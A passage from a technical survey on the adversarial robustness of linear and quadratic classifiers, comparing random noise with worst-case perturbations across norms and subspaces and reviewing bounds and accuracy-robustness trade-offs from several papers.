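$$\Delta_p = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_{p'}}.$$

For the earlier example $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ at the point (3, 4), where $f = 20$, the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is 4. In the maximum norm the distance is 20/7 ≈ 2.86, which the attacker subtracts from both coordinates. In the $\ell_1$ norm it is 20/4 = 5, which the attacker subtracts entirely from the second coordinate because it has the larger weight.

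Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, compared this distance with random noise measured in the same norm. They draw the noise uniformly from all perturbations with an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\eta$, and this limit takes the place of the Euclidean length in the random-noise radius. For $p = 1$ such noise is sparse, like salt-and-pepper specks in a photograph, and for $p = \infty$ it resembles the error from rounding every pixel. They prove that for small enough $\varepsilon$ the gap is of order

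$$n^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2},$$

with constants that depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on $n$, $w$ or $x$.

A rough calculation gives the same expression. If a perturbation has $\ell_p$ norm 1, the $p$-th powers of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $n^{-1/p}$ in size. The signs are random, so most contributions to $w \cdot r$ cancel and its typical size is $n^{-1/p}\|w\|_2$. An attacker with the same budget shifts $f$ by $\|w\|_{p'}$, and the ratio of the two shifts is the factor in the theorem. To make this rigorous, Franceschi and colleagues use known limits on the second and fourth moments of $w \cdot r$. The second moment gives an upper bound on the probability of a large shift, and adding the fourth gives a lower bound through the Paley–Zygmund inequality.

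For $p = 2$ the factor is $\sqrt{n}$ for every $w$, as before. For any other $p$ it depends on how evenly the weights are spread over the pixels. Equal absolute weights give $\sqrt{n}$ for every $p$, and a single nonzero weight gives $n^{1/p}$.

Suppose $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, so the classifier uses only one pixel, and measure lengths in the maximum norm. The noise changes that pixel by an amount spread evenly between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, and the answer changes when this amount reaches $\Delta_\infty$ in the harmful direction. This happens with probability $\tfrac12(1 - \Delta_\infty/\eta)$, so the random-noise radius is $\Delta_\infty/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, random noise needs to be only 2% larger than the attack, whether the image has ten pixels or a million. Noise in the other pixels doesn't affect the answer, but it also doesn't increase the length in the maximum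 norm. In the $\ell_1$ norm, every change adds to the length. The attacker puts the entire change into the one pixel that matters, while noise typically puts only about $1/n$ of its length there, so the gap is of order $n$.

The table gives the gap for $n = 784$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, calculated from the distribution of $w \cdot r$.

| Weights | $\ell_1$ norm | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
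| One nonzero weight | 201 | 12.0 | 1.02 |
| Random (normally distributed) | about 28 | 12.0 | about 17 |
| Equal absolute values | 8.5 | 12.0 | about 21 |

Suppose the random weights are independent standard normal variables. Each has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, so $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.80n$, while $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. The factor for the maximum norm is therefore about $0.80\sqrt{n}$. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the factor for random weights is of order $\sqrt{n}$ for every $p$ above 1, and that for $p = 1$ it approaches $\sqrt{2n \ln n}$, which is only slightly larger.

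Trained weights are not random, so they checked the result on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. They searched for the radius at which 1.5% of noise samples changed the classifier's answer on 1,000 test images. They compared this radius with the factor for random weights, multiplied by a single constant fitted to the measurements, and report a very close match for all the norms they tried.

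The fitted constant cannot be exact for every norm. In the Euclidean norm, where the weights make no difference, the estimate is $0.51\sqrt{n}$ and the normal approximation gives $0.46\sqrt{n}$. In the maximum norm, the estimate is $0.41\sqrt{n}$, while random weights would give $0.64\sqrt{n}$. A close match for large $p$ would therefore mean that the trained classifier's weights are less evenly spread than random weights. This is plausible for digits, since the pixels near the edge of the image contain almost no ink.

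### Gaussian noise that favors some directions

Real disturbances often affect many pixels together, as when a change in lighting brightens or darkens a whole photograph. Franceschi and colleagues describe such noise by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. They scale $\Sigma$ so that the pixel variances sum to 1, then multiply the noise by $\eta$, which gives it a root-mean-square length of $\eta$.

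The shift in $f$ is normal with standard deviation $\eta\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2$, where $\sqrt{\Sigma}$ is the matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. The answer changes with probability $\varepsilon$ when this standard deviation, multiplied by $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, equals $|f(x)|$. Since $|f(x)| = \|w\|_2\Delta$, the gap is exactly

$$\frac{1}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)} \cdot \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}.$$

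The second fraction is the factor in their theorem for Gaussian noise. It equals $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho = \|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2^2/\|w\|_2^2$ is the share of the noise's total variance that lies along $w$. If the noise has equal variance in every direction, $\rho = 1/n$ and the factor is $\sqrt{n}$. If 1% of the variance lies along $w$, the factor is 10, whatever the dimension.

If all the noise lies along $w$, the factor is 1 and the attacker has no advantage. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the gap is then 0.43, which is below 1 because $\eta$ is only the typical length of Gaussian noise. About one sample in a hundred reaches the boundary even when $\eta$ is less than half the worst-case distance. Noise with no variance along $w$ never changes the predicted label.

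If a change in lighting shifts every pixel by the same random amount, $\rho = 1$ for a classifier with equal positive weights and $\rho = 0$ for one whose weights add up to zero. Franceschi and colleagues expect a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$ for a typical $w$, because the average of $\rho$ over all directions of $w$ is $1/n$ for any $\Sigma$. But the noise and the trained weights may both follow the structure of the images, and then $\rho$ can be far from this average.

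### Attacks inside a random subspace

An attacker may also control only part of the input, such as 50 of a classifier's 500 sensor readings. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard modeled a version of this problem in *Robustness of classifiers*. They choose a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ at random and then look for the shortest perturbation in $S$ that changes the classifier's output. They call this perturbation semi-random because the subspace is random but the attacker chooses the perturbation within it. When $m = n$, this is the ordinary worst-case attack. When $m = 1$, the attacker can choose only the direction and distance to move along a random line.

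For a linear classifier the calculation is short. Let $P_S w$ be the projection of $w$ onto $S$, which is the part of $w$ that lies in the subspace. For any perturbation $r$ inside $S$, the shift $w \cdot r$ equals $P_S w \cdot r$, because the rest of $w$ is perpendicular to $r$. The attacker therefore does best to move along $P_S w$, and the shortest perturbation has length

$$\Delta_S = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|P_S w\|_2} = \Delta\,\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|P_S w\|_2}.$$

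Only the angle between $w$ and the subspace matters, so we can fix the subspace and choose the direction of $w$ at random instead. If $u$ is a random unit vector and $S$ contains the first $m$ coordinates, then $\|P_S w\|_2^2/\|w\|_2^2$ has the same distribution as $u_1^2 + \dots + u_m^2$. Each term has mean $1/n$, so the sum has mean $m/n$, and the attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the shortest one.

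Theorem 1 of *Robustness of classifiers* limits how far the ratio strays from this value. For two classes and any $\delta$ between 0 and ½, the inequalities

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta} \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

hold together with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where

$$\zeta_1 = \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \left(\max\!\left\{\tfrac{1}{e}\,\delta^{2/m},\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\right\}\right)^{-1}.$$

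Both constants depend on $m$ and $\delta$ but not on $n$, and approach 1 as $m$ grows. With $L$ classes, the smallest perturbation can lead to any other class, and the guaranteed probability falls to $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$.

A typical input for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, so $n = 150{,}528$ and $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions ($m = 1505$) needs a perturbation about 10 times as long as the shortest one in the whole space. By the theorem, the ratio for two classes is between 9.6 and 10.5 with a probability of at least 90%. For all 1,000 classes, the range is slightly wider, from 9.2 to 10.9. With 10 dimensions, the typical ratio is about 123, less than a third of $\sqrt{n}$. The theorem's range for two classes is much wider in this case, from 75 to 273, and the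 true ratio lies between 91 and 195 for 90% of subspaces.

*Robustness of classifiers* concludes that classifiers remain vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only mildly adversarial, since a perturbation ten times the shortest one may still be invisible. This depends on the length of the shortest perturbation. The linear classifier of 4s and 5s had a worst-case distance of 0.08 for images of length 1. Confining the attack to a random subspace with 8 of the 784 dimensions, about 1%, raises this to 0.79. That is not a small perturbation, since the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class is 0.72.

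### One random line

With $m = 1$, the ratio $\Delta_S/\Delta$ is $1/|u_1|$, and its median is $1.48\sqrt{n}$, or about 575 for ImageNet inputs. The random-noise radius corresponds to another quantile of the same distribution. Noise has a fixed sign, whereas the attacker can move in either direction along the line, so the noise radius for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is the length that suffices for the attacker on 2% of lines. This gives the earlier value of $0.43\sqrt{n}$.

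The average of the ratio over all lines, however, is infinite, because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary and cross it only extremely far away. For large $K$, the ratio exceeds $K$ with probability about $0.80\sqrt{n}/K$. It is more than $10\sqrt{n}$ on 8% of lines and more than $100\sqrt{n}$ on 0.8%. The average is the integral of this probability over all $K$, and every tenfold range of large $K$ adds about $1.84\sqrt{n}$, so the total grows without limit. A simulation that averages the ratio over random lines will therefore never converge, and one should report a median or another quantile instead.

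The average is finite once the attacker has at least two dimensions, because a random plane is much less likely than a random line to be nearly parallel to the boundary. It is about $1.25\sqrt{n}$ for $m = 2$, and only 8% above $\sqrt{n/m}$ for $m = 10$.

### Subspaces that are not random

The rule $\sqrt{n/m}$ holds for a typical subspace, but a chosen one can be far better or far worse for the attacker. A single dimension along $w$ is as good as all $n$, while the $n-1$ dimensions perpendicular to $w$ are useless. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) extends the rule to nonlinear classifiers by replacing $w$ with the gradient of $f$ at the input, the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. It proves that projecting the gradient onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace keeps at least a fraction $\sqrt{m/n} - t$ of its length, with a probability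 of at least $1 - 2e^{-t^2n/2}$. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet input, this fraction is at least 0.09 with a probability of 99.9%.

Some practical attacks need very few dimensions. SimBA, an attack from 2019, perturbs as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. That is 1.1% of the coordinates, so against a linear classifier the perturbation would need to be about 9.5 times as long as the shortest one that changes the classification. An attacker who knows the gradients at many inputs can do better by choosing the directions in which the gradients vary most. If most gradients lie close to a few common directions, a small subspace contains most of the length of nearly all of them.

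A restriction can also come from the definition of a successful attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies true labels set by a linear rule with weights $w_\star$ and allows only perturbations perpendicular to $w_\star$. Such a perturbation cannot change the true label, so any change in the classifier's answer is a real mistake. In the Euclidean norm, the projection formula shows that the shortest successful perturbation has length $\Delta/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. At 30 degrees, this is twice the length needed for the unrestricted attack, and at 0 degrees there are no adversarial examples of this kind.

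### The subspace rule on trained networks

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived a version of the rule for other norms and tested it on neural networks. Suppose the attacker controls $m$ randomly chosen pixels. In the maximum norm, the largest shift is $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute weights of those pixels, which on average is $m/n$ of the sum for the whole image. In the Euclidean norm the squares of the weights add up instead, and the square root turns $m/n$ into $\sqrt{m/n}$. For general $p$, the attacker's shift is about

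$$\eta\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p'}\|w\|_{p'}.$$

An attacker who controls a random 50 of 500 sensor readings needs a perturbation about 3.2 times as large as an attack on all 500 in the Euclidean norm, but 10 times as large in the maximum norm. The formula holds only if many readings affect the classifier. If the classifier uses only one, a random selection usually misses it, and then no perturbation of the selected readings works.

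If a network behaves like a linear classifier near each image, the success of an attack should depend on $\eta$ and $m$ only through the product $\eta(m/n)^{1/p'}$. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, a larger one for the CIFAR-10 photographs and ResNet50, a standard network for ImageNet. For each image they drew a new random set of pixels, then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in a direction that increases the network's loss and pulls it back within the permitted size. They recorded the share of images that the network mislabeled for many combinations of $\eta$ and $m$. (This share includes images that the network already got wrong without an attack, which for ResNet50 is about 27%.)

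The success rates for different $m$ form separate curves when plotted against $\eta$ alone, but the curves nearly coincide when plotted against the product. This holds for all three networks in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. Success rates fell substantially only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. Most of these subspaces consisted of random pixels. Godfrey and colleagues also drew subspaces uniformly from all directions, as the theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* assumes, but only for digits in the Euclidean norm. The results were similar.

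The pattern did not hold in the $\ell_1$ norm. There $1/p' = 0$, so the product no longer depends on $m$, but success in the experiments still did. A linear classifier would show the same dependence, because the best attack in this norm changes the pixel with the largest weight, and a small random selection of pixels tends to have a smaller maximum weight. Godfrey and colleagues estimated this effect for normally distributed weights. The correction improved the match for the smallest selections of pixels in digits but overshot for larger ones. For photographs, success sometimes fell as the permitted perturbation grew, which suggests that the search was failing to find the best attacks.

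Godfrey and colleagues regard the match in the other two norms as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear around each input. A linear model predicts the pattern without any fitted exponent. They also compare the pattern with the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues, which rest on concentration of measure. Applied to subspaces, these bounds would imply that success in both norms depends on $\eta$ alone. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because the bounds come from a chain of inequalities that may lose the dependence on $m$.

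They also suggest that an attacker limited to $m$ dimensions is effectively in the same position as an unrestricted attacker on $m$-dimensional inputs. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they keep the images and the network fixed and vary only $m$. A direct test would need inputs of different dimensions, like the resized images of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. But as the resolution rose in their data, the images of each class occupied an exponentially shrinking part of the input space. Changing $n$ therefore changes the data as well as the attacker's freedom, and the subspace rule accounts only for the change in the attacker's freedom.

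## How robust an accurate linear classifier can be

The gap is a ratio, so it leaves open how large the two distances are. For an accurate linear classifier, the average worst-case distance has a ceiling that depends mainly on how far apart the two class means are. (The mean of a class is the average of all its inputs, like the blurred picture that results from overlaying many handwritten 4s.)

The argument is short if both classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. All inputs of class +1 then lie on the same side of the flat boundary, so their average distance from it equals the distance from their mean $\mu_1$ to the boundary. The same holds for class −1 and its mean $\mu_{-1}$. The two means lie on opposite sides, so the distance between them is at least the sum of their distances from the boundary. The average worst-case distance is half of that sum, so

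$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le \tfrac12\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}\|_2.$$

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version that allows errors and unequal classes. They derived it from a lemma that also covers nonlinear classifiers.

### From the value of f to a distance

The value $f(x)$ is not itself a distance, since $f$ and $10f$ have the same boundary. The lemma therefore needs a link between the two, which Fawzi and colleagues call assumption (A). They suppose that every input has a length of at most $M$, and that there are constants $\tau > 0$ and $0 < \gamma \le 1$ such that, for all $x$ in this region,

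$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}(x) \le \tau\,|f(x)|^{\gamma}.$$

A small value of $f$ then guarantees that the boundary is near. The exponent $\gamma$ allows for functions that are very flat near their boundary. For example, $f(x) = x^3$ is only 0.001 at a distance of 0.1 from its boundary, and it satisfies the assumption with $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\tau = 1$.

Under assumption (A), the lemma states that

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le 4^{1-\gamma}\,\tau\,\Big(p_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[f] - p_{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{-1}[f] + 2\,\|f\|_\infty R\Big)^{\gamma},$$

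where $p_1$ and $p_{-1}$ are the shares of the two classes, $\mathbb{E}_1[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{-1}[f]$ are the averages of $f$ over each class, $\|f\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of $f$ in the region, and $R$ is the risk.

The proof first averages assumption (A) over the data, which bounds $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ by $\tau$ times the average of $|f|^\gamma$. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most the $\gamma$-th power of the average of $|f|$, so it remains to bound the average of $|f|$. If $y = \pm1$ is the true label of $x$, then $|f(x)|$ equals $y f(x)$ where the classifier is right and $y f(x) + 2|f(x)|$ where it is wrong, because $y f(x)$ is negative there. The average of $y f$ is the difference between the two class terms in the lemma. The extra $2|f|$ adds at most $2R\|f\|_\infty$ to the average, because the classifier is wrong with probability $R$.

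The factor $4^{1-\gamma}$ is an artifact of the original proof. Fawzi and colleagues split the inputs into four groups by class and the classifier's answer, then applied Jensen's inequality to each group. Recombining the groups introduced the factor. Applying the inequality once to the whole distribution, as above, avoids it. For linear classifiers the factor is 1, because $\gamma = 1$.

Fawzi and colleagues cite results from algebraic geometry that guarantee that suitable constants exist for a very wide range of functions on a bounded region, with $\gamma = 1$ for piecewise linear functions. But calculating a numerical limit requires the value of $\tau$, and they left finding useful values for neural networks to future work.

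### The bound for linear classifiers

For $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the worst-case distance is exactly $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, so assumption (A) holds with $\tau = 1/\|w\|_2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The lemma then leaves three terms to bound:

- The class means contribute $w \cdot (p_1\mu_1 - p_{-1}\mu_{-1})/\|w\|_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of $p_1\mu_1 - p_{-1}\mu_{-1}$.
- The constant $b$ contributes $b(p_1 - p_{-1})/\|w\|_2$. If $|b|$ were larger than $M\|w\|_2$, every input would get the same label. Excluding this case limits the term to $M|p_1 - p_{-1}|$.
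- The errors contribute $2\|f\|_\infty R/\|w\|_2$. Since $|w \cdot x|$ and $|b|$ are each at most $M\|w\|_2$, this is at most $4MR$.

Together they give the theorem for linear classifiers:

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le \|p_1\mu_1 - p_{-1}\mu_{-1}\|_2 + M\big(|p_1 - p_{-1}| + 4R\big).$$

If the classes are equally common and $b = 0$, the limit on $|f|$ halves, and the bound becomes $\tfrac12\|\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}\|_2 + 2MR$.

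The first term measures how well a linear classifier can distinguish the classes. It depends only on the data, so no training method can change it. The bound has to rise with the risk because an inaccurate classifier can be very robust.

The theorem is loose when there are many errors. The exact contribution of the errors is $2R$ times the average distance of the misclassified inputs from the boundary. The theorem replaces this distance with its largest possible value, $2M$.

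### Images of lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bound with images of √n by √n pixels. Each image in class +1 contains one vertical line, and each image in class −1 contains one horizontal line. The lines have brightness 1 on a background of 0. They then add a small number $a$ to every pixel in class +1 and subtract it from every pixel in class −1. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line and might never notice the difference in brightness.

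A linear classifier cannot use the line's direction, because the vertical and horizontal images both average to a uniform gray over all positions of the line. Without the offset $a$, the two class means would therefore coincide, and no linear classifier could separate the classes. With the offset, the means differ by $2a$ at each of the $n$ pixels, so they are $2a\sqrt{n}$ apart. Every error-free linear classifier therefore has an average worst-case distance of at most $\sqrt{n}\,a$.

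The classifier $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_i x_i - 1$ reaches this limit. It responds only to total brightness, and its value is $\sqrt{n}\,a$ for every image of class +1 and $-\sqrt{n}\,a$ for every image of class −1. Its weight vector has length 1, so these values are also signed distances to the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues set $a = 0.1/\sqrt{n}$, which fixes the worst-case distance at 0.1 for every image size. For images of 5 by 5 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.02 is enough to reach the boundary, while the nearest image of the other class is 2.84 away. For 50 by 50 pixels, the required change is 0.002 per pixel, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. A quadratic classifier can respond to the direction of the line instead and does not have this weakness.

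Fawzi and colleagues also computed the best possible trade-off between risk and distance for the 5 by 5 images, by trying every way a linear classifier can divide the ten images. They describe their bound as reasonably close to this exact curve. With one of the ten images misclassified, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1.01, and the true maximum from 0.1 to 0.51.

However, that higher average is not much of an improvement. To approach 0.51, the classifier has to put one image on the wrong side of the boundary, about 2.45 away from it, and leave four correctly classified images almost on the boundary. The misclassified image supplies nearly half of the total, because $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ includes wrong answers. An average worst-case distance is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the risk.

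### The bound on digits and photographs

For the two earlier tasks, Fawzi and colleagues compared the measured worst-case distance with the mean-difference term alone. The table adds the risk term, using the training errors of the two linear support vector machines. Every image has length 1, so $M = 1$. The full bound assumes equally common classes.

| | 4s against 5s | Airplanes against automobiles |
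|---|---|---|
| Measured average worst-case distance | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mean-difference term | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Training error | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| Risk term, $4MR$ | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Full bound | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Distance between classes, $\kappa$ | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The theorem guarantees only the full bound, which includes the risk term, although the mean-difference term alone looks like a good prediction in both cases. For the photographs, the full bound is larger than $\kappa$, so it rules out almost nothing of interest. If both boundaries passed through the origin, the risk term would halve, but the bounds would still be 0.24 and 0.35, several times the measured distances.

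The exact form of the error term explains why the shorter comparison still works for these two classifiers. If the misclassified photographs lie as far from the boundary as the average photograph, at 0.04, they contribute $2 \times 0.145 \times 0.04 \approx 0.01$, not 0.58. The closeness of the class means therefore plausibly explains why these two classifiers are fragile, but it remains unproved that every linear classifier with 14.5% errors must be equally fragile.

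The class means are much closer together than individual images of different classes. With equally common classes, the mean 4 and the mean 5 are 0.28 apart, while a typical digit is 0.72 from the nearest digit of the other class. Averaging over different handwriting and positions removes most of what distinguishes the digits, and a linear classifier's average response depends only on what remains. Fawzi and colleagues expect the same in most image tasks, where objects of one class vary greatly in position and shape. They add that people usually apply linear classifiers to features computed from the image rather than directly to its pixels. Robustness to changes in those features need not carry over to changes in the pixels.

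### Two Gaussian classes

In the most studied case with an exact solution, two equally common classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and every pixel has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. The norm of an input can also be arbitrarily large, so no finite $M$ bounds it and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does not apply directly.

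The best linear classifier has $w = \mu$ and $b = 0$. An input's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side, is normally distributed with mean $\|\mu\|_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(\|\mu\|_2/\sigma)$. An attacker who may add any perturbation of length up to $\eta$ moves every input $\eta$ closer to the boundary or across it, which reduces the accuracy to

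$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2 - \eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

An accuracy of 99% requires $\|\mu\|_2 = 2.33\sigma$ in any dimension, but a typical input has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or $55\sigma$ for $n = 3072$. An attack of length $2.33\sigma$, about 4% of the input's length, lowers the accuracy from 99% to 50%, no better than guessing. Random noise of the same length has almost no effect, and random noise as long as the input still leaves an accuracy of 95%.

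*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a requirement between these two extremes that lets the classifier fail on a share $\varepsilon$ of the permitted perturbations. For a linear classifier, the exempted perturbations form a spherical cap containing the most harmful directions. The remaining perturbations move the input toward the boundary by at most about $\eta\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\eta$. In the example above, exempting the worst 1% of perturbations raises the accuracy from 50% to 98.7%.

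Classes in high dimensions can still be hard to confuse. The example keeps $\|\mu\|_2/\sigma$ fixed as $n$ grows, so each pixel carries less evidence about the class. If the evidence per pixel stayed constant instead, $\|\mu\|_2$ would grow in proportion to √n. The accuracy would then approach 100%, and the worst-case distance would remain a constant fraction of the input's length.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no nonlinear classifier can do better on such data. For any classifier, there is a linear one with $w = \mu$ that errs no more often, with or without a Euclidean attack. An attack effectively expands the region where a classifier errs by $\eta$ in every direction. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability from this expansion,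 so it is the best shape for the error region. Dobriban and colleagues choose such a half-space for each class, then use a classical result on hypothesis tests to show that the two can be the two sides of a single boundary.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

When the two classes are equally common, the same classifier is best with and without an attack, so robustness doesn't require giving up accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues show that this is no longer true when one class is rarer. A Euclidean attack has the same effect as moving each class mean toward the other by $\eta$. This weakens the evidence in each input, so the best classifier relies more on which class is common, and its boundary shifts toward the rare class.

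In one of their examples, $\sigma = 1$, $\|\mu\|_2 = 1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and a rare class makes up 20% of the inputs. Their formulas give these error rates.

| Classifier | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answers with the common class | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the classifier that is best on unaltered inputs does worse than one that ignores the input. *A Fundamental Accuracy--Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) notes that this conflict worsens as the classes become more unequal. With a third class whose mean lies between the other two, a slight change in the class proportions can abruptly change the best robust classifier. If the region for the middle class is thinner than $2\eta$, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the region only causes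 errors. The best robust classifier therefore either gives the middle class a wide region or never chooses it.

Correlated pixels, or pixels with unequal noise, create a conflict even between equally common classes. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise. As *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) recounts, the best weights without an attack are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which favor directions with little noise even if the class means barely differ there. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the best linear weights under a Euclidean attack are, up to a positive factor,

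$$h = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \tau\|h\|_2 = \eta.$$

(This $\tau$ is unrelated to the constant in assumption (A).) The attack thus has the same effect on the choice of weights as extra noise of variance $\tau$ in every direction.

Suppose there are two pixels with noise variances 1 and 0.01, and $\mu = (2, 0.2)$. Without an attack, the best weights are (2, 20), and their accuracy is 99.8%. An attack of length 0.5 reduces this to 23%. For this attack $\tau$ is 0.3, and the best robust weights are about (1.54, 0.65). Their accuracy is 98.1% without the attack and 93.8% with it. The first classifier is a case of boundary tilting, because its large weight on the second pixel adds less than two percentage points of accuracy but makes it very easy to fool in that direction.

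In the maximum norm, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the noise is equal and the classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each coordinate of $\mu$ toward zero by $\eta$ and sets those with absolute value below $\eta$ to zero. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, one pixel has mean 2 and 400 others have mean 0.1. Using all the pixels gives 99.8% accuracy, which falls to 44% when an attacker may change each pixel by 0.2. Using only the strong pixel, as the robust classifier does, gives 97.7% without the attack and 96.4% with it.

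### Learning the means from examples

These calculations assume that the class means are known. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many training examples a classifier needs to learn the means well enough to be robust. Their two Gaussian classes have $\|\mu\|_2 = \sqrt{n}$ and noise of order $\sigma = n^{1/4}$, and the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\eta$.

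Multiplying a single training example by its label gives $\mu$ plus noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear classifier using this vector as its weights $w$ has an error rate of at most 1% on unaltered inputs if $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $n^{1/4}$. The noise in the weights mostly averages out in the inner product with a new input. An attacker, however, can exploit every noisy weight, because a maximum-norm attack shifts the classifier's output by $\eta\|w\|_1$, and noise makes $\|w\|_1$ larger.

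With $n = 3072$, $\sigma = 4.5$ and a mean of +1 or −1 at each pixel, a classifier whose weights come from one example is 99.6% accurate. But changing each pixel by about 0.27 is enough to move a typical input to the boundary. Averaging 20 examples raises the required change to about 0.85, and using the true means would raise it to 1. The number of examples needed for robustness is of order $\eta^2\sigma^2$, which in this model is of order $\eta^2\sqrt{n}$.

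No learning algorithm can do much better. If the means are drawn from a standard normal distribution and the number of examples is below a constant times $\eta^2\sqrt{n}/\ln n$, Schmidt and colleagues prove that any classifier learned from them errs on nearly half of the attacked inputs. Their attacker computes the best estimate of $\mu$ from the training examples, subtracts it from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Given only the training data, the attacked inputs of both classes have the same distribution. With few examples, the estimate is small enough at every pixel to stay within the attacker's limit. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) later gave optimal upper and lower bounds on the number of examples.

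The √n in this result is a number of training examples and comes from the choice of $\sigma$. It is unrelated to the √n gap between random noise and attacks.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe data on which linear classifiers are much less robust than a simple nonlinear one. Every pixel is +1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class with probability $\tfrac12 + \beta$. With 784 pixels and $\beta = 0.1$, each pixel matches only 60% of the time, but a linear classifier that counts matches is almost never wrong. The class means are only $4\beta = 0.4$ apart at each pixel, so an attacker can erase the difference by changing every pixel by 0.2. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier keeps a small error rate against changes above $3\beta$, here 0.3. A nonlinear classifier that first rounds every pixel back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues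 added a similar rounding step to neural networks for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, and the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the step made no significant difference.

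## Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier depends on products of pixels, so it can detect patterns that cancel out in a linear classifier's weighted sum. Its simplest form is $f(x) = x^\top A x = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}x_ix_j$, where $A$ is a symmetric $n$ by $n$ matrix. A suitable rotation turns this into a sum of squares, $f(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. Rotations preserve Euclidean lengths and the distribution of random noise, so we can use these coordinates throughout. The matrix must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, since otherwise every input gets the same label.

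For quadratic classifiers, the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks can range from just above 1 to infinity. It depends on the eigenvalues and the input as well as on $n$ and $\varepsilon$, which alone determine the gap for linear classifiers.

### The shortest perturbation

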